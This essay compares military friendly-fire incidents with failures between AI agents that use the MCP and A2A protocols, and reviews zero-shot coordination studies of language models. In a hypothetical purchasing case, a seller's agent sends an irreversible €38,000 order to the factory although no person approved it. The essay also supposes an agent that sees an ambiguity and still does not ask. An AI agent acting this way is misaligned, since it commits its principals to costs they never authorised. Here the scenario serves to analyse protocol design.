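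Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

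An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The person who gave the order meant "ready" as a preparation, but the order allowed the machine to fire. The safeguard depended on everyone knowing the battery's mode, which the order did not mention.

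The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Its task force counted a third friendly fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The task force found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

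The task force also found that people tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis routinely exchanged data, and that each system matched and incorporated the others' tracks. But the links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design were "simply not there", so a battery could be "very much alone". This finding is about the campaign in general, and the task force cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of each incident.

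### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile greatly affects how much a crew should trust an alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly classified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile:

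41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1 false targets

Crews would then have seen about four friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, alongside nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on their screens would have been friendly aircraft, even though the software identified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. The results of the real campaign were similar. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or about one friendly aircraft engaged for every 20,000 flights.

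The rate per flight also doesn't count every chance for a mistake, because one aircraft might pass several radars. Patriot had about 60 firing units in the campaign. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and limiting false targets to four would have required an error rate of one in 600,000. The Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions and warned that even very unlikely failures could kill.

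The same software would be much safer in a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly flights. With 900 enemy missiles and 410 friendly flights, an error rate of one false target per 10,000 friendly flights would produce an average of 0.04 false targets, so a crew that fired at every alarm would almost always be right. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited such heavy missile attacks. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is much less traffic to confuse with a missile. Engineers adapted that mode for Patriot, which would not always operate with so little other traffic around.

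The calculation spreads errors evenly over all flights, but they probably cluster. Any aircraft with a silent transponder that descended towards the same battery in the same way as the Tornado might have triggered the same alarm. The calculation also fits the F/A-18 less well, because the software tracked a missile where there was nothing, rather than mistaking the aircraft for one. The number of such errors would depend more on radar interference than on the number of flights.

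After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports closer checks but doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, because it is hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that everything that went wrong was in that paper. He thinks a supervised system becomes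 fully automatic when its operator has too little training.

### Stale labels on USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its two crew ejected. The second missile passed within two plane lengths of the other aircraft. The ship's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group that night.

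The Gettysburg could recognise friendly aircraft electronically by querying them with IFF or by receiving the positions they reported over Link 16. Both methods had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 failed completely for about three hours that evening, according to an Air Force Times report on the Navy's investigation. It came back more than two hours before the ship fired, but investigators still listed its position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

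TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators as saying that the IFF system sometimes displayed stale replies. It also failed to correlate replies with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements. When that happened, the ship could receive both a friendly reply and a track of the aircraft without linking the two.

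The Washington Times (2025) reports that the sailors on duty had taken over while the aircraft were returning, and that nobody had told them IFF was failing. The aircraft appeared as "unknown". Most friendly aircraft would have replied if IFF had been working, so the label would then have been some evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. Because IFF was broken, it mainly showed that the equipment had not made a match. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

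Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the attack so that a helicopter could land. The night's air defence plan had not reached every unit. The captain was surprised to learn that some aircraft from the earlier strike on Yemen had switched to defending the ships.

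Investigators found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available, but accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

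The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the attack to too little joint training, poor cohesion and sailors who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The summary leaves out the equipment, but according to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. The Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Better training might have helped this crew notice the fault, but other ships would still have had it.

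### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the main reported causes into the three groups. It treats Rogers's account of the track numbers as correct, although Fogarty did not adopt it.

| Case | Component fault | Interface failure | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A gun jammed during the surface fight, and the ship's sharp turn to use another threw equipment around | Aegis released a track number that the captain was still using; warnings went out on frequencies the pilot may not have heard | The identification supervisor linked an IFF reply from the airport to the airliner; the Sides's captain did not report his doubts |
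| Tornado, 2003 | The transponder failed without a cockpit warning | Missile criteria and flight routes did not take account of each other; the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Commanders relied on an isolated battery with permissive firing rules |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false missile track | An order to prepare launchers made them fire | The director did not abort the missile, though Hawley disputes the blame |
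| Gettysburg, 2024 | Link 16 failed repeatedly; IFF displayed stale replies | IFF replies did not correlate with CEC tracks; the new shift did not learn of the fault | The captain fired despite contrary evidence; the watch captain delayed a cease-fire |

Some of these entries could be classified differently. Carlson chose to stay silent on the Sides, but his choice rested on a hidden assumption about what the Vincennes's crew could see. The IFF defect on the Gettysburg was an interface failure between two of the ship's systems, although a pilot approaching the ship could fairly call it a fault in the ship. The classification depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of a component, which usually depends on who would have to make the repair.

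In every row of the table, an interface failure made another problem harder to catch. A broken transponder is an ordinary fault, and it could have been harmless if aircraft routes had kept clear of the batteries. Interference can create a false track on any radar, and someone might have had time to notice it if the standby order had been understood correctly.

### The losses of 2026

Four more American fighters have been lost to apparent friendly fire during the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three of them, all F-15Es, over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research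 Service figures also listed the three as friendly fire losses.

Several accounts of the cause have circulated without official confirmation. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that, if genuine, suggests the pilot was close enough to see at least one of the aircraft. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports Iranian pilots' claim that their own raid caused the confusion, though the pilots had an interest in taking credit.

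On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). CENTCOM had not released its full findings by 7 December (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*).

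Neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait has published a cause for either event. IFF, data links, orders and individual misjudgement all remain possible causes, so these losses are evidence that friendly fire still happens, but they do not yet show why it happens.

### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

The most obvious objection is that people made the decisions in these cases, often while frightened or tired and with a few minutes to act. One way to test this objection is to imagine a program in the person's place, with the same information and rules.

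A program would probably have fired on the Tornado too, because the crew that shot it down was following its rules of engagement and a program would have followed the same rules. In the F/A-18 case, a program did launch the missile, after a person gave an order meant as preparation. On the Vincennes, a program that looked up the aircraft as "4474" would have received the A-6's data, as the operator did. But a program that followed the airliner's own track would have detected that it was climbing, and stress would not have affected how it read the altitude. The Gettysburg case supports the comparison least, because investigators thought people had enough evidence to hold their fire, and a program that weighed all of that evidence might have done so.

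The way the parties formed their beliefs carries over best to autonomous agents. They acted on track numbers, labels and equipment reports that mostly came from elsewhere, and they rarely had a way to tell when one had gone out of date. The dialysis clinic's purchasing agent could have the same problem. Suppose the wholesaler's system merges two duplicate orders, keeps one order number and later gives the other to a different customer. If the clinic's agent asks about the old number, it could receive a valid and truthful answer, "delivered", about someone else's fluid. An agent can also take the lack of an error message as a sign that all is well when the monitoring software has stopped working, much as the Gettysburg's crew trusted its IFF.

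The parties in the military cases shared a goal, so the cases are weak evidence about companies whose interests differ. Carlson kept quiet out of misplaced trust, but a wholesaler might keep quiet about a fault for commercial reasons.

American forces bought and operated most of the equipment under common standards, and their crews had trained with it for years, so most of it was not independently built in the sense that matters for AI agents. These cases might therefore understate the risk for agents from unconnected companies, which start with less in common. But many software agents can wait for an answer, and an order for dialysis fluid can often be corrected after it is sent, so the comparison does not show that failures between such agents will be more frequent or more serious.

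These cases also cannot show how often mismatches cause harm, because investigators study shootdowns in detail, while the many wrong labels that someone notices in time leave much less of a record. Problems are also easier to fix inside a military hierarchy. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy could order a software correction for every affected ship, and after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force could stop Patriot units from firing. No single commander has that authority over two companies' agents, so preventing harm depends more on what their shared protocol already requires of them.

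## What do AI agent protocols settle, and what do they leave open?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as databases and order forms. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, now hosts both.

Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The developer guide *A2A v1.0* reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A (Ghumare, 2026).

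Both specifications use capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. An agent can still conform to a specification if it ignores every SHOULD.

### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the program that connects a language model to the server. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. The model picks a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and input values. The server then returns a result marked "complete", or one marked "input_required" if the server needs something more, such as a confirmation. After an "input_required" result, the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database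 company, wants to use this step to confirm the price of a new project, or a command that would delete data, before its tools act.

Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) has required each request to state the protocol version and what the client can do, and servers must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection. If a customer fills a shopping basket over several calls, for example, the server issues a basket number and the model sends it back each time. A field visible to both sides thus replaces the unstated assumption that they have the same record of the conversation.

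The *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to check all inputs and control access. A server that publishes a schema for its results must also return results that fit it. MCP recommends, but does not require, that implementations follow its rules for logging in over the web and that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Clients and servers may agree on their own login method, and the names they give for themselves are unverified.

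The protocol leaves the meaning of a value to the server. One sample tool in the specification returns the weather, and its schema requires the temperature to be a number. The unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's description, which validation software does not compare with the value. The sample result is 22.5, but a server reporting the same temperature in Fahrenheit would send 72.5, which would also pass validation. Another sample tool on the same page does report in Fahrenheit.

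### How A2A works

A2A's designers assumed that neither company can see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. A buyer does see the seller's Agent Card, a file that the seller publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card lists where to send messages, which protocol versions the agent accepts, how to log in, and the agent's skills, each described in free text with a few keywords. Ghumare notes that A2A defines no semantics for skills, so either a model has to judge which agent fits a task or someone has to maintain a lookup table by hand.

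The buyer's agent sends a message whose parts each hold text, a file, a web address or structured data. The seller's agent can answer directly or create a task, which has its own number and state. A task can be submitted, working, or paused for more input or an authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A ninth state covers tasks whose condition is unknown.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encryption for agents in real use. The seller's agent must authenticate every request, validate its inputs, report events in the order they happened and give each new task a unique number. Unique task numbers guard against the kind of mix-up that may have happened on the Vincennes, but the rule does not cover order numbers inside a seller's own data. The protocol's timestamps must be in Coordinated Universal Time, but a deadline inside an order can be in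 any time zone.

The seller decides what each skill involves, what counts as "completed" and which customers may do what. It may also sign its card, which lets a buyer check that nobody has altered the card. Ghumare points out that the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key.

### An order marked "authorised"

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists placing orders with outside suppliers as one use of A2A. Suppose a dialysis clinic needs a water-treatment unit, which the seller builds to order and does not take back. The clinic's agent marks an order "authorised" if the price is within budget. A manager reviews large orders the next morning, and the clinic assumes that nothing is final before then.

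The seller's agent takes "authorised" to mean that a person has approved the purchase. It holds orders that lack such approval and sends the others straight to the factory. Both companies therefore have a rule that a person must approve an irreversible purchase. The clinic's agent sends this message:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
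        "mediaType": "application/json",
        "data": {
          "item": "WTU-200",
          "quantity": 1,
          "price_eur": 38000,
          "status": "authorised"
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The seller's software first checks the login credentials, which are the clinic's. It then checks the message, which has the required identifier, a permitted role and at least one part. The part must contain exactly one type of content, here structured data. *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for the A2A data format, allows that data to be any value in JSON, a common text format, so the protocol doesn't restrict what the status can be.

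The order would still pass if the seller used its own stricter schema that required the status to be "draft", "authorised" or "withdrawn", or if it offered an MCP tool with a true-or-false field named "authorised". A validator compares the word with a list of permitted words, but each company defines the word in its own instructions and code, which the validator never receives.

The seller's agent orders the unit from its factory and reports the task as completed. The next morning the manager rejects the purchase, and the clinic's agent asks to cancel it. The seller's agent returns the standard error for a task that has already ended. Every message was valid, but the clinic owes €38,000 for a unit that no person approved.

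A2A has a way to prevent this. An agent that needs human approval before a destructive action can move the task to the "authorisation required" state, which according to Ghumare grants no permission by itself. But the seller's agent would pause only if it determined under its rules that approval was missing, and here the field appeared to supply that approval.

The companies could replace the status with separate fields for the budget and the name of the person who approved the order. A2A lets them define such fields in an extension, a published addition to the protocol. The rules favour the seller, however. If the seller marks an extension as required, its agent must return an error to any buyer that does not support it. If the buyer asks for an extension that the seller does not support, the seller's agent should ignore the request and carry on. A careful buyer would therefore check the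 Agent Card for the extension and refuse to order if it is missing.

Who can impose such a repair depends on how the companies are connected. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can define the word and enforce the definition. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the members can adopt a definition together, but none of them can impose it alone. The open internet has no central authority, so the clinic and the seller would have to discover the mismatch themselves.

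### Six kinds of hidden assumption

The use of the word "authorised" involved an unstated assumption about authority, and the clinic's belief that the order could wait involved another about who would stop it. The military cases include both of these kinds of assumption and four others.

| What an agent assumes | Military example | Example between a clinic and a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Who the partner is | The Vincennes's crew linked a military reply from the airport to an airliner | The clinic's agent trusts a copy of the seller's card that lists a fraudster's address |
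| What a term refers to | Track number 4474 had passed to another aircraft | An order number now belongs to another customer |
| What a default or silence means | An order to make launchers ready caused a battery in automatic mode to fire | No reply means "still working" to one agent and "not received" to the other |
| How fresh a status is | The Gettysburg's equipment displayed old identification replies | "In stock" was true yesterday |
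| Who has authority | F-15 pilots attacked without asking the command officer, who expected them to ask | "Authorised" means within budget |
| Who will stop the action | The Sides's captain assumed that the Vincennes had better information | Each company assumes that the other has a person checking |

The protocols address identity more than anything else. A2A's login rules can establish that a request comes from the clinic's account, and a signature can reveal a copied agent card. Neither shows which purchasing policy the clinic's agent follows.

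Protocols do less to keep terms distinct. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names need to be unique only within one server, so a client that uses two servers may find a tool named "search" on each. MCP recommends adding a prefix to tell them apart, but warns that the servers' names may also be identical.

The A2A and MCP specifications define how to interpret some omitted values. An A2A request with no version number counts as version 0.3, and an MCP client must treat a result with no type as complete. Both rules let newer software work with older software, and they are safe as long as the developers on both sides know them.

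A2A was less clear about whether an agent that sends a message has to wait. In the specification's April 2026 text, one section required the call to return immediately, while another required it to wait by default until the task ended or paused. Google's reference and Ghumare's guide both follow the waiting rule. Suppose the seller's agent waits 20 minutes for the factory before it replies, but the clinic's developer expected an immediate answer and set the software to give up after one minute and resend the order. A2A allows agents to detect duplicates by the message's identifier but does not require them to, so the clinic could end up with two units.

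Both protocols give agents some help in judging whether information is current. An MCP server states how long a client may reuse its list of tools, which is five minutes in the specification's example. An A2A status can include the time the agent recorded it, but this is optional. An agent that has agreed to send notifications about a task's changes must try to deliver each one at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. A buyer that loses its connection can also miss messages, and the specification warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. If the clinic's screen shows "working", the task may still be running, or it may have failed and the notification never arrived.

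The documents address authority mainly as a matter of access. Under Agentic AI Foundation guidance for developers, the server has to check the caller's identity on every call, because knowing a shopping basket's number does not entitle an agent to use it. This check prevents one customer from emptying another's basket, but it does not establish whether the customer's manager wants the purchase.

The protocols leave the most uncertainty about whether an action can be stopped. An A2A agent will try to cancel a task on request, but the specification does not guarantee success. MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but does not specify which company employs that person.

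### Protocols carry questions but rarely require them

Yuan and colleagues found the same imbalance across the 18 protocols in their survey. Most had increasingly mature rules for delivering messages, defining schemas and tracking a task from start to finish. Few offered much support for clarifying a request, establishing shared context or verifying that an action matched what the sender meant. Developers therefore handle these problems in prompts or in software written for one pair of systems. Yuan and colleagues call this technical debt, because someone has to maintain these fixes and each new partner may need another.

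A2A has a built-in way to ask for clarification, so the claim that current protocols lack one is too strong. In its specification's example, a customer asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent pauses the task to ask where the customer wants to fly from and to. MCP's "input_required" result is similar. Both protocols support such questions, but neither requires an agent to ask one when a word could have two meanings.

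Such a rule would be hard to write, because the agent first has to notice the ambiguity. A missing departure city is easy to detect, but nothing is missing from the clinic's order, and the seller's agent has only ever used one definition of "authorised". A rule based on consequences would probably be the most useful. For example, a protocol could require an agent to state its interpretation and wait for agreement before any irreversible purchase. The seller's agent would then have told the clinic's agent that it took "authorised" to mean "approved by a person", and the clinic's agent could have checked that against its own records.

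The survey compares what protocols provide, so it cannot show how often agents misunderstand each other in practice or how well the private fixes work. A company that has spent months testing its software with one supplier may have settled every important term without help from a protocol.

### Earlier languages with formal meanings

In the 1990s researchers tried to build meaning into the protocol itself. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL) label each message with the act it performs, such as informing, requesting or proposing. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is understood as making a promise as well as describing one.

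FIPA-ACL defined these acts in formal logic, in terms of what agents believe and intend. An agent that informs another of a fact must believe the fact and intend the other agent to believe it. A message could also name an ontology, a formal dictionary of the terms in its content. In principle, the clinic could have sent a request naming a purchasing ontology that defined "authorised" as "approved by a named person".

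Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited use of these languages to the ontologies, which people had to write and maintain by hand. The ontologies were often too rigid for open-ended work and awkward to combine with ordinary web software. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, add that FIPA-ACL's ontology field was only a label. The standard gave agents with different dictionaries no way to reconcile them. It would therefore have been least helpful to companies with no previous contact, which needed the most help.

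A standard that defines honest informing in terms of belief is also difficult to test or enforce. An outsider can check whether a message has the right form, but not whether another company's program believes what it sends.

Both explanations are brief and come from researchers who argue for newer approaches, and neither includes data on how many organisations used the languages or why they stopped. The explanation about effort is still convincing because it fits what replaced the languages. MCP and A2A require a few fields and some descriptive text, which a developer can write in an afternoon, whereas a shared ontology requires companies to reach an agreement.

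### Can language models work out the meaning?

Defenders of the newer protocols can reply that older agents needed formal dictionaries only because they could not understand ordinary language. A language model can read a description, notice that an order is large and irreversible, and ask whether a person has approved it. If it can do this reliably, free text is an advantage because it can express conditions that no one thought to standardise.

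The reply is strongest where the context contains a clue. If the clinic's message had mentioned a review the next morning, a good model would probably have held the order. The actual message contains no such clue, so a model can only fall back on what most buyers mean. Suppose 95 per cent of buyers use "authorised" to mean human approval. The seller's agent would then interpret the word correctly 95 times in 100. Better language skills alone would not improve on that, so the agent would have to ask what the buyer meant.

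Asking would be worthwhile here. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that costs €38,000, the expected loss is

0.05 × €38,000 = €1,900

which is far more than the cost of one extra message. But the clinic bears the loss, while the seller bears the delay and the risk of losing a sale. A seller that trained its agent to complete orders quickly might get one that understands the ambiguity and still does not ask.

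Fleming and colleagues, who propose a protocol layer for agreeing on definitions, compared three ways for a model to handle unclear requests. In the first, the model had to answer at once, guessing if necessary. In the second, it could choose to ask a question first. In the third, it checked the request against a schema and asked about anything unclear. The tests used general-knowledge questions, many of which had several valid interpretations, and flight bookings, some of which left out the choice of airline.

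Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 35 per cent of the ambiguous general-knowledge questions correctly when it had to guess, 44 per cent when it was allowed to ask, and 52 per cent with the schema. When allowed to ask, it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question, so it asked about at most one in ten. It asked far more often on the ambiguous flight bookings, where its accuracy rose from zero to 67 per cent, or 72 per cent with the schema.

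A further test helps to explain the difference. The researchers kept the checking procedure but removed the list of possible interpretations. Accuracy fell from 51 to 35 per cent on a sample of the ambiguous general-knowledge questions, almost as low as guessing, but stayed at 72 per cent on the flight bookings. The model could notice a missing airline without help, but it often needed to see the alternatives before it recognised that a complete question had more than one meaning. The clinic's order is more like the general-knowledge questions, because every field is filled in.

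This is modest evidence against relying on inference. The researchers tested their own proposal, ran each test once, and used an automated partner that always answered correctly. Newer models may ask more often. The tests also did not involve two companies' agents with different private definitions, the situation that matters here.

A better test would have separate teams build buying and selling agents, each with its own written definition of "authorised" that the other team never sees. The organisers would vary whether the message contained a clue and whether the seller could reverse the purchase. They would count both harmful purchases and needless questions about clear orders, because an agent that questions every order would avoid harm but be useless. They would then repeat the test with a definition both teams had agreed in advance. If the agents did about as well without the agreed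 definition, even when the message held no clue, the case for standard meanings would be much weaker. Existing experiments on first meetings between independently built agents cover part of this, but most measure success at a shared task rather than irreversible harm.

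## Do independently built AI agents coordinate when they first meet?

Two agents that share a goal and know all the rules can still fail to coordinate, because many tasks have several equally good solutions and the agents have to pick the same one. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone follows the same convention. Zero-shot coordination means working with an independently built partner at the first meeting, without joint training or prior agreement about the task.

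*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself and soon settles on one of the nine, scoring a full point every time. In cross-play, it is paired with an agent trained separately, which has probably settled on a different lever. If both choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play would never lead an agent to it.

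### The gap between self-play and cross-play

Hu and colleagues compared how well AI agents play with copies of themselves and with each other in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to help each other build stacks, and can score up to 25 points. The researchers trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time, varying the network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Testing agents only with copies of themselves could not have revealed this mismatch, because copies give each hint the same meaning.

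Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. An agent then can't rely on a code such as "red means discard", because its partner may see red as blue. This raised the cross-play average to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

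These agents were small networks trained only on Hanabi, and the remedy worked less well with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. Agents from separate companies may also differ in more ways than agents from one team's software. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) considers differences in implementation details.

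### The Cat and Dog game

Language models start with more in common, because their developers train them on much of the same human writing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough for agents to coordinate, using nine small games that each isolate a coordination problem. They built two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each move on its turn. A code agent writes a program in advance that can play either role. The researchers told the agents that their partners would come from elsewhere and asked them to aim for a high score with those partners.

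The code agents used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. To limit costs, the researchers mostly paired each text agent, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast, with a copy of itself and mixed models in only a few games.

In one of those games, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, or she can signal for free by turning on a light on Bob's side or leaving it off. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a small guaranteed reward, which is 1 point if Alice stops and 0.5 if Bob does.

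Removing the wall costs 5 and lets Bob guess correctly, so it yields a sure 5. If Alice signals and Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p*, the pair can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. Nothing in the rules favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so Alice has no reason to put *p* above 0.5. At 0.5, the signal is worth nothing on average. Once Alice has signalled, Bob does better to guess than to stop if he is more than 52.5 per cent sure, a much lower threshold than hers.

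A population of signallers may score lower than one that always removes the wall, even if most of the signallers share a code. If 80 per cent use one code and the rest use the reverse, two agents picked at random agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and signalling earns 3.6 points on average. About 85 per cent would have to share a code before the signallers did better.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that a guaranteed 5 was very safe. It signalled anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention, because a light is a kind of warning, and did not consider stopping. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. A developer who tested it only with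 copies would have concluded that the code worked.

Other models had no consistent code. Grok 4.1 Fast and the large Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then almost always turned the light on for both animals, as if a copy would understand a signal that had no fixed meaning.

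Code agents showed the widest gap. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when one model had written both roles together, and −0.51 when the roles came from programs written by different models. Many programs tried to match animals and signals by alphabetical order, but they ordered the signals differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" and, wrongly, "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Hayler and colleagues also note that translation can reverse alphabetical order, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

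Familiar words can still help agents coordinate. In another game, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a card in its partner's hand. Text agents from different companies did about as well as people, because the cards' features supplied real clues. But agents can choose differently when a clue conflicts with another good reason. When a lever marked with a big red arrow had a slightly lower payoff than another lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff. Either choice would have been sensible if both models had made it.

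### Newer models and more reasoning

More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat and Dog at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.86 at its highest. With more reasoning, it more often invented a convention and assumed its partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast also did best at its lowest setting, but its scores varied too much between games to show a clear trend.

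Three newer models moved the other way. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. Google's models, by contrast, seem to have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice, scored exactly 5 in every game with every partner, which is what it would score if it always removed the wall. Its predecessor had signalled. A company therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent better at first meetings, and upgrading one agent could break a convention that had been working.

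The researchers could not tell whether the models failed because they reason poorly about what a partner will think or because they do not recognise that no convention exists. Many models were also reluctant to accept the certain loss of 5 points, even though the gamble was worth less.

### Short shared instructions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Under their handwritten version, agents must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it is using, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. The developers don't need to know which task their agents will face.

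This worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. In a later test with four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 16 pairings averaged 3.3 points without the instructions, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with them. Worked examples from other games raised the average to only 4.3, though that figure is rough because each pairing played only five games. Agreement between developers may matter less in this game than the remedy suggests, because Alice can remove the wall on her own, and any competent agent playing Bob will then guess correctly.

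The results for code agents across all nine games were much weaker. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Game | What the agents must do | One model wrote both roles | Two models | Two models with shared instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
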